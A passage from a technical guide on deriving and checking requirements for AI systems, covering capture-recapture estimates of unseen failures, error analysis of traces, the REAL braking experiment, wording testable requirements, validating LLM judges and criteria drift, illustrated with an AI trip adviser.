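Together, the reviewers have found 24 + 20 − 12 = 32, so about 8 remain unseen. For small numbers, El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, recommend Chapman's correction, which adds 1 to each count and subtracts 1 from the result. Here it gives (25 × 21) / 13 − 1, or about 39.

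The calculation assumes that the reviewers are independent and that all failure modes are equally easy to find. In practice, some are obvious and others subtle. Suppose there are 20 of each, and each reviewer finds 80% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones. On average, each reviewer finds 20 failure modes, 13.6 of which the other also finds. The estimate comes to about 29 when the true number is 40, even though the reviewers worked independently.

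In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) tested capture-recapture on requirements documents containing 15 to 29 known defects, with software professionals at NASA as reviewers. The method tended to underestimate the number of defects, sometimes substantially with fewer than four reviewers. Briand and colleagues recommend the jackknife estimator, a more elaborate version that allows some defects to be harder to find than others.

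Reviewers who think alike make the problem worse. Suppose there are 40 failure modes, and a developer has two similar language models read the outputs. They find 24 and 20, as before, but because they notice the same things, 18 are on both lists. The estimate is (24 × 20) / 18, or about 27. The models have found 26 between them, so the developer concludes that one is missing, when 14 are. Berlin and Swanda warn that models from the same family share biases, and *Not Self-Decidable* found that models can also err together. Pairing a model with a travel agent would be safer, but the estimate is still best treated as a minimum.

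The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer specialises in passports and the other in mountain weather, their lists will hardly overlap, and the formula will greatly overestimate the number of unseen failures. The same happens if nobody realises that "refused entry" on one list and "no visa advice" on the other are the same failure mode. In the NASA study, two people merged the lists before anyone counted the overlap.

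The formula also cannot account for failures that the outputs could not show. If both reviewers read only domestic itineraries, the eight unseen failure modes do not include the missing visa reminder, no matter how independent the reviewers are.

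## From observed errors to requirements

To turn a bad reply into a requirement, developers have to describe what is wrong with it, find out whether the fault recurs, and work out why it happens. Error analysis, which engineers adapted from qualitative research, covers the first two steps. The third step needs a separate diagnosis, because the same bad reply can come from a missing requirement, a system that doesn't follow its requirements, or a false belief about the world.

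### Reading, noting and grouping

Developers usually read traces. A trace is the complete record of a session, from the user's first message to the final reply, including any searches the system ran along the way. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, divide the work into four steps:

1. Collect traces. About 100 varied ones are a good start, and a team without users can generate requests and run the system on them.
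2. Write notes (open coding). Someone who knows the domain reads each trace and writes down, in their own words, anything that looks wrong.
3. Group the notes (axial coding). The team sorts similar notes into failure modes and counts the failures in each.
4. Repeat until new traces neither reveal new failure modes nor change the existing ones.

The reader should annotate at least the first 30 traces alone. After that, an AI agent can search the rest for similar failures, and the reader accepts or rejects each suggestion. *AI Evals*, a longer guide from the same course, explains that an agent's guesses can bias the reader if they come too early. The guide draws on experience teaching more than 5,000 engineers and product managers and presents its advice as opinion, not as the result of controlled trials.

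During open coding, the reader usually needs to note only the first failure in a trace, because later ones often follow from it. If the trip adviser mistakes July for January, its advice on clothes, festivals and weather will all be wrong, and correcting the month should correct the rest. The reader looks for causes later, and also records faults that have nothing to do with the model. *AI Evals* gives the example of a support agent that tells a customer an order has shipped but provides no tracking link. The reader records the missing link even if the agent has no way to look it up, because the customer still needs it.

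The guide also advises against writing a detailed rubric first, since people checking items on a list may overlook anything that isn't on it. Readers' standards also change as they read, which is known as criteria drift. For example, a support agent may follow company policy by passing refund requests to a human, and the developer may realise how frustrating this is only after reading several conversations.

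Suppose a travel agent reads 100 random traces from the trip adviser and the team groups the notes as follows (the numbers are made up):

| Failure mode | One of the notes | Traces |
|---|---|---|
| The schedule is impossible | "Great Wall *and* Summer Palace before lunch?" | 14 |
| The reply ignores something the user said | "She said her father uses a wheelchair" | 9 |
| The reply leaves out entry rules | "Flying to Xi'an, nothing about a visa" | 4 |
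| The reply recommends a dangerous activity | "This trail floods in July" | 1 |

As with the FMEA scores, severity should come first in ranking the failure modes, followed by how often each one occurs among the requests it can affect. Impossible schedules were the most frequent error by count, but the flooded trail could kill someone. And if only 20 of the 100 users were going abroad, the adviser left out the entry rules in 20% of the cases where they mattered.

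These frequencies are meaningful only because the traces were sampled at random. Once an agent starts searching for more failures of a known kind, the counts mostly reflect what it searched for. *AI Evals* recommends keeping some random traces in every batch, mainly so that reviewers still find failures nobody is looking for.

Grouping errors takes more judgement than counting them. The guide warns that a language model might put "app crashes after login" and "login takes too long" into a group called "login issues", although one is a stability problem and the other a performance problem. A simple check is whether a single change could plausibly fix everything in the group.

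For most small and medium-sized companies, *AI Evals* recommends letting one domain expert decide what counts as a failure. This avoids prolonged arguments, but a second reader is still useful for catching what the expert misses, as with the customer interviews described earlier.

Researchers have used the same method on a larger scale. MAST, a 2025 taxonomy of failures in systems where several AI agents work together, is based on 200 traces from seven such systems. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines each, and six expert annotators identified 14 failure modes in them, grouped into three categories. To check the labels, three annotators independently labelled 15 traces, and their agreement was high (Cohen's kappa of 0.88). But 15 traces are too few to test agreement on the rarer failure modes.

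### How stable the categories are

Cohen's kappa measures how much two readers agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p₀ is the share of decisions on which they agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Correcting for chance matters because most failure modes are absent from most traces, so two readers who nearly always answer "no" will agree most of the time. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people labelled traces of AI agents and agreed on 86.8% of decisions, but their kappa was only 0.47. This implies a chance agreement of about 75%, since (0.868 − 0.75) / (1 − 0.75) ≈ 0.47.

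Readers can improve their agreement by practising on shared examples. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) classified 705 user reports of failures in open-source language models. The team first labelled 50 reports and discussed its disagreements until it agreed on how to apply the categories. Agreement, measured by kappa, then stayed above 0.92. However, a taxonomy can have a high kappa and still be of little use for fixing the system.

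The counts can also depend on arbitrary choices in the procedure, such as the order in which categories are tested. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, had a language model inspect the answers of twelve models to maths problems in eleven languages. One category was for answers that included a necessary detail but then dropped or misused it, and another was for answers that started correctly but went wrong at a later step, with the error carrying through. Half of the 1,546 failures fitted more than one category, nearly always these two, but the program recorded only the first category whose test matched.

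The share of failures labeled "dropped detail" ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%, depending on the order of the tests. It was the most common category in three of the six orders, and "later error" was the most common in the other three. A developer who had seen only one of these results could easily have worked on the wrong problem. Letting each trace carry several labels avoids this dependence on order, and the developer can then report the share of failures that show each fault.

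Beesetty also asked native speakers to judge 179 of the answers. They agreed almost perfectly with the inspecting model on whether an answer was correct (a kappa of 0.93), but hardly at all on whether a wrong answer had dropped a detail (0.09). A second group of native speakers agreed reasonably well with the first (0.66), so people could apply the category. But the model had received a broader definition than the speakers, a different example and a different form of question. When Beesetty gave it the human instructions word for word, its agreement with the second group rose from 0.15 to 0.64. Developers who use a model to classify failures should therefore give it exactly the same definitions and examples as their human readers.

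Some of the disagreement came from the test itself. The Bengali and Chinese translations of one problem lacked a clause that the reference answer depended on. Models that correctly solved the problem as written were marked wrong, and the inspecting model attributed this to faulty reasoning. Before writing a requirement in response to a failure, a team should check that the request made sense and that the expected answer was right.

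### Automated error analysis

Since 2025, researchers have automated both the notes and the grouping. In *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge*, Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues (2025) use a language model to identify the most important fault in each failed output. The model then takes the faults one at a time and adds each to an existing type or starts a new one. The researchers compared different models' notes with their own on 297 failures from 12 datasets, covering tasks such as translation and question answering. The strongest models, including GPT-4o, identified the same fault as the researchers in about two thirds of cases.

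Another model judged whether the two notes matched, and was right only about 85% to 90% of the time. Chirkova and colleagues also left out failures with several faults, which made the task easier. The models they tested are now well out of date, so the two-thirds figure is best read as a starting point.

*ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to about 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 datasets. For each failure, a model lists what a correct answer would need, checks the output against that list, and labels the first major error. It can consult correct answers from other models. It then builds categories from the labels, revising the categories with each new batch. This produced 17 categories that covered 95.2% of the failures.

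The reported accuracy of 92% comes from a fairly easy test. A second model compared the assigned category with a random one and chose the better fit, so guessing would have scored 50%. Choosing between two similar categories, such as "logical reasoning error" and "incomplete reasoning", would have been much harder.

The second most common category was "missing required element", which includes answers that address only part of a question or ignore a constraint. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues note that researchers have paid little attention to it. A reply that never mentions visas belongs in this category, but the method would probably not find it in the trip adviser's logs, because both automated systems start from outputs already identified as wrong. A maths problem has a reference answer that can identify errors, but a trip to China has no reference itinerary, so a person still has to notice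 that something is missing.

Models do better when someone else has already defined the failure modes. In *AlphaDiana*, a language model agreed with the two human readers at least as well as they agreed with each other (an average kappa of 0.54 against 0.47). *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) gave human experts, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 the same guidelines for classifying errors, and agreement between humans and models was at least 0.57. A common mistake is to apply a label too often. *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (2026) describes a model that confused passages discussing a criterion with passages using it. A model that checks the trip adviser for visa advice might similarly count "I can't help with visa questions" as visa advice.

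Finding the failure modes is harder to delegate to a model. Bakshi (2025) reports in *Standout Ideas from Lesson 3 and Chapter 4 of the Course Reader* that when Husain and Shankar's class had ChatGPT group a set of notes, ChatGPT left out the category "Did not invoke tool". *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* classified its reports by hand, partly because new kinds of failure are often absent from a model's training data.

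*Automating Error Analysis* (Husain, 2026) describes a tool by Shankar that keeps a person in charge of the notes. While the person annotates, an AI agent updates the list of failure modes, checks earlier traces for each new pattern, and picks the next traces to read. This seems a good division of labour, because rereading 60 old traces whenever a new failure mode turns up is the sort of work that people skip.

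### Diagnosing a failure

Once the team has identified a failure mode, it has to decide what to change. In the relation D, S ⊨ R, a requirement may be missing from R, the system may not satisfy the specification S, or an assumption in D may be false. A repair that fixes one of these problems can be useless for another, so testing quickly for each is worthwhile.

**The requirement was never stated.** This is the diagnosis when the reply violates no sentence in the prompt or the list of requirements, as with the missing visa reminder. *AI Evals* reports that many teams find their system violating "preferences they never actually specified", such as a wish for short replies, and recommends correcting the prompt before building any automated check. Before the team adds the requirement, someone with authority over the product should agree that the omission is a fault, since a company that sells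 only domestic trips may not care. The team can then confirm the diagnosis by adding the missing sentence and running the same requests again. If 18 of 20 replies omitted the visa reminder before and only one does afterwards, the missing sentence was the main problem.

**The requirement was stated but not followed.** Here, the team can point to the sentence in the prompt and show that it applies to the request and that the system had the information it needed. Suppose the prompt tells the adviser to clarify ambiguous preferences. A user asks for "somewhere warm, not too far", and the adviser plans a week in Sanya without asking where the user lives or what "far" means. The same model can answer differently each time, so the team should run the request perhaps 20 times. If the adviser nearly always skips the question, the instruction may be unclear or may conflict with another, such as one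 to always provide a full itinerary. If it skips the question only occasionally, the team probably needs an automated check to measure how often this happens and whether changes reduce it. *AI Evals* recommends saving expensive checks for failures of this kind, which persist after the prompt is clear.

**The requirement rested on a false assumption.** Developers can test for this by asking whether the user would still have come to harm if the system had followed every instruction perfectly. Suppose the adviser now reminds every user going abroad to check the entry rules, but the call centre keeps hearing from travellers who were turned away at the border. The transcripts show the reminder at the bottom of a very long reply. The developers had assumed that users would read it before booking. A stricter instruction to include the reminder would change nothing, but asking users to confirm their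 passport before they see the itinerary might help.

When a model lacks information the team assumed it had, the resulting error is easy to mistake for a failure to follow instructions. Suppose the prompt tells the adviser to recommend only museums that are open, and it sends a user to one that closed last month. The team can add the current opening hours to the request and run it again. If the adviser now avoids the museum, it was probably following the instruction using outdated information, and the fix is to connect it to a source of current opening hours.

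A failure can recur for a different reason after the team fixes it. Once the team adds the visa instruction, the remaining omissions happen because the model did not follow it. When those are gone too, travellers may still ignore the reminder.

### From failures to obstacles

Bennaceur and colleagues turn this kind of diagnosis into a repeatable process called REAL, short for "Requirements Engineering for mAchines that Learn - and Fail". In its three phases, developers find failures, work out what the failures have in common, and repair the system or its requirements. They then test again.

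To find failures, developers write a grammar that defines what a test scenario can contain:

`scenario ::= actor environment behaviour`

For the automated braking system, the actor might be a child, the environment might be a foggy street, and the behaviour might be crossing from left to right. A search program generates scenarios, runs them in a driving simulator, and builds new scenarios from those in which the car hits someone, brakes late or brakes for no reason.

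Some of these failures do not matter, because the scenario is impossible or outside the conditions the system is meant for. Bennaceur and colleagues call these failures spurious. A failure is valid only if

D(θ), S ⊭ R and Φ_valid(D(θ)) = true

Here, θ represents the scenario's settings, such as the pedestrian's size and the amount of fog. The first part of the condition means that the system violates the requirement under those settings, and the second means that the settings pass a check for being realistic and in scope. In the braking example, a failure in 50% fog is valid because cars drive in such weather, while extreme fog is outside the intended conditions. Developers should write this check before they see the results, because afterwards they may be tempted to declare an embarrassing failure out of scope.

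The distinction is harder to apply to a chatbot, since users can type anything. For the trip adviser, a request to book a flight is out of scope because the company has decided not to handle bookings. But a request for a trip that starts on 31 June is a valid test, because people mistype dates.

In the second phase, developers group valid failures and describe each group as an obstacle, the same concept that analysts use when they search a design for possible failures. An obstacle O must imply that the requirement fails, and it must also arise in the scenarios where the system failed (D(θ), S ⊨ O). If the car hit a child in one run, for example, the obstacle might be "the pedestrian appears too small in the camera image", which suggests further tests with an adult farther away or a person in a wheelchair.

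The repair can then take place at four levels:

- Data: collect or create examples of the conditions that caused the failure.
- Model: choose a different model, retrain it in another way or change its decision thresholds.
- System: leave the model alone and change what surrounds it, for example by adding a cautious fallback.
- Requirement: restate what the system must achieve, or under which conditions.

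For the trip adviser, these might mean adding example replies about transit visas, switching to another language model, having a program withhold the itinerary until the user says which passport they hold, or deciding that the product serves only residents of one country. The last option reduces what the product does, so the company should make that decision, not the developer alone.

### The braking experiment

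Bennaceur and colleagues tried REAL on the automated braking system, varying one or two conditions at a time. With weather and clothing fixed, the pedestrian detector consistently failed to recognise children with enough confidence to trigger the brakes, but was fairly stable for adults. Bright clothing caused late braking for an adult in at least one case. In 50% fog, the system always missed children and sometimes reacted late to adults. The researchers grouped the failures into three obstacles: small pedestrians, poor contrast with the background, and poor visibility.

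They then tried repairs at each level. Four of them have measured results:

| Repair | Level | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A larger detector | Model | Average precision rose from 0.47 to 0.55, but failures at short distances persisted |
| Fine-tuning on 1,000 labelled instances of child pedestrians | Data | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 0% in normal weather; successful braking in 50% fog rose from 0% to 100% |
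| Brief retraining on 50 labelled failures | Data | Detection confidence rose by less than 5%; failures with children and fog persisted |
| Cautious braking | System | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8% (2 of 25 runs) |

With cautious braking, the car starts to slow down when the detector is 30% confident that it sees a pedestrian, and brakes fully above 85%. This needs no retraining, but a car that reacts at 30% confidence will presumably also slow down for things that are not pedestrians. After an earlier change to the model, the detector missed fewer children, but the car braked unnecessarily more often. For the fifth repair, the researchers revised the requirements to include limits on visibility, thresholds for speed and confidence, and graded guarantees for uncertain cases.

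The larger detector was an improvement that did not help where it mattered. Bennaceur and colleagues blame its processing time, which rose from 5.62 to 7.22 milliseconds per image. That explanation seems incomplete, because a car at 50 km/h travels only about two centimetres in the extra 1.6 milliseconds.

The fine-tuning result is impressive but probably overstates the method's benefit. The original detector was trained on COCO, a collection of ordinary photographs, whereas the 1,000 new examples came from the same simulator as the tests. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning what simulated people look like, which would not help on a real road. The tests also used few runs. The fog test before the repairs used five runs per type of pedestrian, and even five successes out of five are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 45%. For cautious braking, 2 collisions in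 25 runs are compatible with a true collision rate from about 1% to 26%.

It is also hard to tell why the 50 failures were not enough, because only about 45 of them went into training and they differed from the 1,000 examples in kind as well as number. Still, developers should not count on adding a handful of corrected cases to repair a systematic weakness.

Bennaceur and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one simplified system in a simulator and did not compare REAL with any other way of finding requirements. The fine-tuning might have worked just as well for a team that had simply noticed the car hitting children. No stakeholders took part, so the researchers chose the goals and decided which failures were acceptable. They also grouped the failures largely by hand, which would not scale to thousands of scenarios. The cycle is not guaranteed to end, because each repair can cause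 new failures.

### Rules that fit only past errors

The main objection to deriving requirements from errors is that they show only what the current system gets wrong on the inputs somebody happened to read. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) provides some evidence for this. It studied teams of AI agents that each keep their own information, whereas the systems behind MAST shared a workspace. Several failure modes in the new setting had no counterpart in MAST, such as agents never discovering a capability that another agent has. Three of MAST's failure modes, including lost conversation history, did not arise. Developers who had used MAST as their list of requirements for these teams would have tested for those three and missed the new ones.

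*AI Evals* recommends repeating the analysis after any major change, including a new model. It suggests reading at least 100 new traces in each cycle, typically every two to four weeks, and 10 to 20 a week in between. This keeps the list current, although it is a lot of reading for a small team. A requirement can still apply after the error that revealed it stops occurring. For example, if a newer model mentions visas without being told to, the developers can remove the instruction from the prompt, but they should keep the test because travellers still need to know about visas.

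Repetition does not help find requirements that the current model meets by luck. If the adviser always gives prices in the user's own currency, nobody will write a note about it, and the next model may switch to yuan. Readers can catch some of these requirements by also noting what good replies do that users depend on. Bennaceur and colleagues mention a related technique that derives obstacles from both successful and failed runs.

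Another part of the objection is that developers tend to write a rule for the case in front of them. After reading about a family without a Chinese visa, a developer might add "For trips to China, mention the visa", which wouldn't help a user going to Vietnam. Overcorrecting to "Always mention visas" would bother people planning a weekend in their own country. Describing the obstacle first helps because the developer has to say what the failures have in common, which here is that the trips cross a border and the traveller doesn't know the entry rules. The developer can then try the new rule on requests they didn't use to write it, such as 20 trips to other countries and 20 domestic ones.

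*AI Evals* advises developers to write automated checks for "errors you discover, not errors you imagine", because language models can fail in too many ways to predict. It makes an exception for clear constraints, such as never mentioning a competitor. The advice works well for impossible schedules and ignored preferences, which turn up quickly and do limited damage. But waiting is too dangerous when a suggested hiking route kills someone once in 10,000 conversations, because by the time the failure appears in a trace, a user may already be on the trail. For critical errors, the guide suggests deliberately provoking the failure before building a check for it, which requires someone to have imagined the failure first.

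## Wording requirements so that they can be checked

After interviews, hazard analysis and error analysis, many items on a developer's list are still rough notes, such as "schedules should be realistic". Two readers can disagree about whether a reply meets a requirement like that, and an automated check may apply it in a way the developer would reject.

### Rules for wording

Yang and colleagues put rules for wording in the prompt when they had a language model propose requirements for their trip adviser. Each requirement should test exactly one thing, and checking it should be almost like evaluating a true-or-false condition in a program. It should not refer to a particular input or be so general that it would fit any task. One of their bad examples is "The output should provide examples in fewer than 280 characters", which combines two requirements. If a reply fails, the developer can't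 tell from the result which one to fix.

A requirement also needs to state which requests it applies to. Even Yang and colleagues' final list breaks some of these rules. The first and last drafts below come from that list, and the middle one is the kind of rule a developer might write after reading a single bad itinerary.

| Draft | Problem | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| "The output should be friendly, casual, and enthusiastic about travel." | It combines three conditions and doesn't define any of them | "The reply does not criticise the user's budget or tastes." "The reply addresses the user as 'you'." |
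| "Don't put the Great Wall and the Summer Palace in one morning." | It refers to a single example | "No day in the itinerary includes more than three hours of travel between sights." |
| "The output should contain a section explicitly stating safety guidelines specific to solo traveling." | It has no scope, so a family of four would get advice on travelling alone | "If the user says they are travelling alone, the reply gives at least one piece of safety advice for solo travellers." |

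Rewriting a requirement can lose part of its meaning. A reply can meet both new tone requirements and still sound cold, so the developer may want to keep a broader requirement about tone, with examples of replies that pass and fail. The three-hour limit is a product decision that the vague version let everyone avoid, and a travel agent should probably make it.

The condition in a conditional requirement should normally depend on the request, not on the reply. Suppose a user asks for a trip to China and Vietnam, and the adviser forgets Vietnam. If the requirement is to give entry rules for "every country in the itinerary", this mistake also excuses the adviser from giving Vietnam's. In *SIGIL* (2026), which evaluates AI agents, an agent that takes the wrong branch of a procedure likewise still has to meet the obligations of the right one. Sometimes it is sensible for the condition to depend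 on the reply, as with a formatting rule that applies only if the reply contains a table.

A requirement's scope can also be limited to part of the reply. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) had models write documents in which each requirement applied either to one section or to the whole text. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 out of 1 when requirements applied to sections and 0.71 when they applied to the whole text. Eight of the nine main models scored higher when requirements applied to sections. The two kinds of task also differed in other ways, so the wording of the scope may explain only part of the gap.

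### Choosing between code and a language model

In *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024), nine practitioners used a tool called EvalGen to build validators, both in code and with a language model. To check formats, counts and fixed phrases, they generally preferred code, which they could read and correct themselves. They wanted a language model for fuzzier criteria, though they found its judgments harder to trust.

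Some requirements need both a language model and a program to check them. *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) checks that an abstract has at least 100 words by having a language model find the abstract and a program count the words. The three-hour limit in the table could be checked the same way, with a model extracting the sights for each day and a program looking up the travel times.

Code can give wrong results when it checks a poor stand-in for the requirement. For example, a search for the word "visa" would pass a reply that wrongly tells a traveller "You won't need a visa". *SPADE* (Shankar, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar fault in checks that GPT-4 wrote. For the criterion "avoid unrelated ideas", the code searched the output for phrases such as "unrelated".

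The SPADE tool derives validators from the edits developers make to their prompts. Its creators studied the histories of 19 applications, each with three to 11 versions of the prompt. In their example, a developer asks for a "concise" note recommending a film, then changes the instruction to set a limit of 100 words, which code can check. The tool examines every version because developers sometimes try to save money by deleting an instruction while still expecting the same behaviour.

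A few edits to a prompt can produce more than 50 candidate checks, many of them redundant or wrong. SPADE uses a small number of graded outputs to look for the smallest set of checks that catches enough bad outputs without rejecting too many good ones. On nine applications, it selected 14% fewer checks than simpler methods, and its rate of false failures was 21% lower. But edits mostly reflect problems the developer has already noticed, so a prompt's history won't yield a check about visas if nobody has ever mentioned them in the prompt.

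### Evaluation plans and requirements that do not apply

A language model judges more predictably if it has a procedure to follow. Yang and colleagues had one model draft a step-by-step evaluation plan for each requirement and another carry it out. A plan for the visa requirement might be:

1. From the user's messages, list the countries on the trip and the country where it starts. If there is only one country, return "not applicable".
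2. Find every sentence in the reply about visas or entry rules.
3. Check whether any of them tells the user to look up the rules for their own passport. A statement that the user needs no visa does not count.
4. Return "pass" if there is such a sentence, and "fail" otherwise.

Writing the plan shows that the requirement doesn't specify what to do when the user hasn't said where the trip starts. The developer can decide this once in the plan so that the validator doesn't have to guess each time.

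Yang and colleagues' validators return "true" when a requirement does not apply. This works for a filter that blocks bad replies, because a domestic itinerary doesn't need a visa reminder. But counting these cases as passes in an average makes the system look much better than it is. Suppose 40 of 200 test requests are for trips abroad, and the adviser includes the reminder in 10 of those 40 replies. It meets the requirement for 25% of the trips abroad, but if the other 160 replies count as passes, its score is (160 + 10) / 200 = 85%.

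In general, if the requirement applies to a share a of the requests and the system meets it in a share s of those, the inflated score is

1 − a(1 − s)

With a = 20%, this gives:

| Trips abroad with a reminder | Score on applicable requests | Score if "not applicable" counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 40 | 0% | 80% |
| 10 of 40 | 25% | 85% |
| 30 of 40 | 75% | 95% |
| 40 of 40 | 100% | 100% |

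Suppose an AI travel adviser is required to mention visas when a trip is abroad, and one request in five is for such a trip. If domestic trips count as passes, an adviser that never mentions visas scores 80%, and would score 95% if only one request in 20 were for a trip abroad. Counting domestic trips also hides improvement. If the adviser goes from mentioning visas on 25% of trips abroad to 75%, its score rises only from 85% to 95%. The developer should therefore score only the requests to which the requirement applies, and report how many there are. A separate requirement can cover unnecessary visa reminders on domestic trips.

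Qi and colleagues exclude cases where a conditional requirement doesn't apply. All 15 models they tested followed conditional requirements less often than plainly stated ones. GPT-4o, for example, followed 35.1% of the conditional requirements and 58.0% of the plain ones. These models are old now, but the results suggest that a developer who inflates the score by counting inapplicable cases as passes might not notice such a problem.

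### Measuring agreement with people

Before relying on a validator, the developer should compare its verdicts with a person's. Two measures from SPADE and EvalGen are more informative than overall agreement:

- Coverage is the share of bad outputs that the validator flags.
- The false failure rate is the share of good outputs that it flags.

Suppose a travel agent reads 100 replies about trips abroad and judges 20 of them bad. The validator flags 16 of the bad replies and 8 of the 80 good ones. Its coverage is 16/20 = 80%, its false failure rate is 8/80 = 10%, and its verdicts match the agent's on 88 replies. A validator that passed everything would match on 80, but its coverage would be zero. High coverage is worth many false failures when the check is for dangerous hikes, but false failures do more harm when the check makes the adviser rewrite its reply while the user waits.

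In a test by Shankar and Zamfirescu-Pereira's team, EvalGen selected validators for two applications using 16 graded outputs each. For summaries of medical calls, the validators caught only 33% of the bad outputs and rejected 10% of the good ones. For product descriptions, they caught 73% of the bad outputs but rejected 39% of the good ones. Today's models are better judges, but they still make mistakes. Goldstein and colleagues used a 2026 model called Gemma-4-31b as a judge, and its F1 score against human verdicts was 0.73. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

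If failures are rare, a random sample may contain too few of them to measure coverage. For each requirement, Yang and colleagues sampled ten outputs that the validator had passed and ten that it had failed, where they could. A person agreed with 95.6% of the 1,095 verdicts. This is reassuring, but there was only one annotator, who compared each verdict with their own judgement and may have been swayed by the verdict. Because the sample was balanced by verdict, the agreement rate also does not show how many bad outputs the validator would miss in ordinary use.

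Another quick test is to reverse the answer and see whether the verdict changes. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) had a model write one reply that met a medical criterion and one that violated it. The judge, a small model from 2024, correctly reversed its verdict in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. When the researchers reversed the criterion instead of the reply, the judge changed its verdict in 16.8% of cases for one set of replies and 32.2% for another. Some pairs may not have been true opposites, and a stronger judge would probably do better. The test is still worth using because a developer can write a reply with a visa reminder and one without it in a few minutes.

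More detailed criteria help judges give consistent verdicts, according to *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026). But a judge can be consistently wrong, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that agreement among several model judges is not enough to validate them either. Even an unchanged validator can agree with people less often when the cases change, which *PromptOps* (2026) calls "judge drift". A validator tested on holiday requests may do badly when business travellers start using the adviser, so the developer should compare its verdicts with people's again on recent replies.

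### How criteria drift

Comparing a validator with a person assumes that the person knows what they want. The EvalGen study, which introduced the term "criteria drift", casts doubt on this. All nine participants had built applications with language models. They had up to 40 minutes to create checks for a system in which GPT-3.5 extracted up to three well-known people or other entities from each of 100 tweets.

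EvalGen could suggest criteria, which the participants edited. Participants graded outputs as good or bad while EvalGen wrote candidate checks for each criterion, and EvalGen then chose the checks that best matched their grades. Two participants graded some outputs before choosing any criteria. One of them said this had revealed rules that weren't in the prompt. Another participant, who had started with criteria, thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

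Participants changed their criteria by adding new ones when they saw new kinds of bad output and by reinterpreting the ones they had. Two participants at first failed any output containing an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Another participant noticed that the system sometimes turned "#Nike" into "Nike", and had to decide whether a rule against hashtags allowed this. One participant twice gave a bad grade just to be consistent with earlier grades. When asked whether the final checks matched their grades, participants gave an average rating of 3.8 out of 7.

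### Learning or fitting

Some of this drift is clearly learning. The hashtag rule was ambiguous, and the participant discovered this by seeing a case it didn't settle. The change to the proper-noun rule looks more like fitting the standard to the system, since nothing in the study suggests that the participants had found a use for entities that weren't proper nouns. They had just seen that the model often produced them.

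Shankar and Zamfirescu-Pereira's team doubt that criteria would settle even with more time, because people adapt them to the outputs they see. They compare this to courts, where new cases keep raising new questions, and to teachers who revise a marking scheme as they read students' answers. Their study can't show whether this is right, because the participants had only just been given the task and had no users to answer to. Some of the change in their criteria may have come from working out what the task was.

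Later research suggests another explanation, that people's judgements are noisy. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas twice, typically about three weeks apart, with one idea included both times. The two ratings of that idea agreed only moderately (an intraclass correlation of 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the average rose by just 0.44 on a ten-point scale, which was not statistically significant. The weight that researchers gave to qualities such as originality and feasibility also stayed stable. So people can keep the same priorities and still score the same item differently.

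People can change how they rate the same idea from one round to the next, which affects anyone who tunes a system to one round of grades. Zhang, Wang and Chen used the first ratings to adjust how their system selected ideas. Results seemed to improve in the second round, but the improvement disappeared once they corrected for changes in how people rated the repeated idea. The correction is noisy because it relies on one idea per person.

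There is also some evidence that reading outputs can teach people to value the wrong features. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who evaluated chatbot answers over three rounds tended to reward dense answers with many references, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. If this happens, reading more outputs won't improve a criterion.

A developer can usually tell whether a change to a requirement reflects learning or just fits the outputs by asking whether it makes sense to someone who hasn't seen them. For example, "Include transit countries, because some of them require a visa" makes sense to such a person, but "Accept replies that cover only the first country, because the adviser usually forgets the others" doesn't, since border guards will apply the same rules whatever the adviser forgets. It also helps to keep the old wording, regrade earlier outputs under the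 new one, and try both wordings on replies from a different model. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a reporting checklist for language-model judges, asks whether the criteria changed after tuning and what made the developers stop.

### Teaching people to write requirements

Most people who write prompts have no training in requirements. In *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?*, Ma, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested whether a short course could help. They randomly assigned novices to two groups and analysed the results of 30 people, 15 in each group. Before and after training, participants saw examples of a working game and a chatbot, such as a customised Connect4 and a trip adviser, and wrote prompts to reproduce them. Their scores combined the share of reference requirements that the prompt stated correctly with the share of intended features that appeared in GPT-4o's output.

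One group spent 40 minutes practising only writing requirements. A chatbot pointed out missing or incorrect requirements, and ambiguous ones could lead to a deliberately flawed game. For example, if someone wrote "Use keys to move pieces" for Tetris, the pieces might move upward. The other group watched a 20-minute video on prompt engineering and practised with ChatGPT.

The first group's average score rose by about 19 percentage points, from 21.9% to 40.9%, while the second group's rose by 0.7 points. A tool that automatically improves prompts raised the second group's gain to only 7.3 points. The tool never added an unusual requirement such as "Cross out the winning cells" unless the participant had mentioned it. When the researchers repeated the test with o3-mini, a stronger model at the time, the gains were 23 and 2 points, so better instruction-following made good requirements slightly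 more valuable.

The experiment provides good evidence that novices can quickly learn to state requirements more completely. After training, they left out an average of 3.2 requirements instead of 5.6, though the number of incorrect or ambiguous ones rose slightly, from 0.5 to 0.7. The experiment provides much less evidence that training helps people find requirements nobody has thought of, because the examples showed the behaviour that participants had to describe. The tests also closely resembled the first group's practice and immediately followed it. Someone who did well on them might write an excellent visa requirement after seeing a reply with a visa reminder, but not think of visas without such an example.

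## Choosing which requirements to keep

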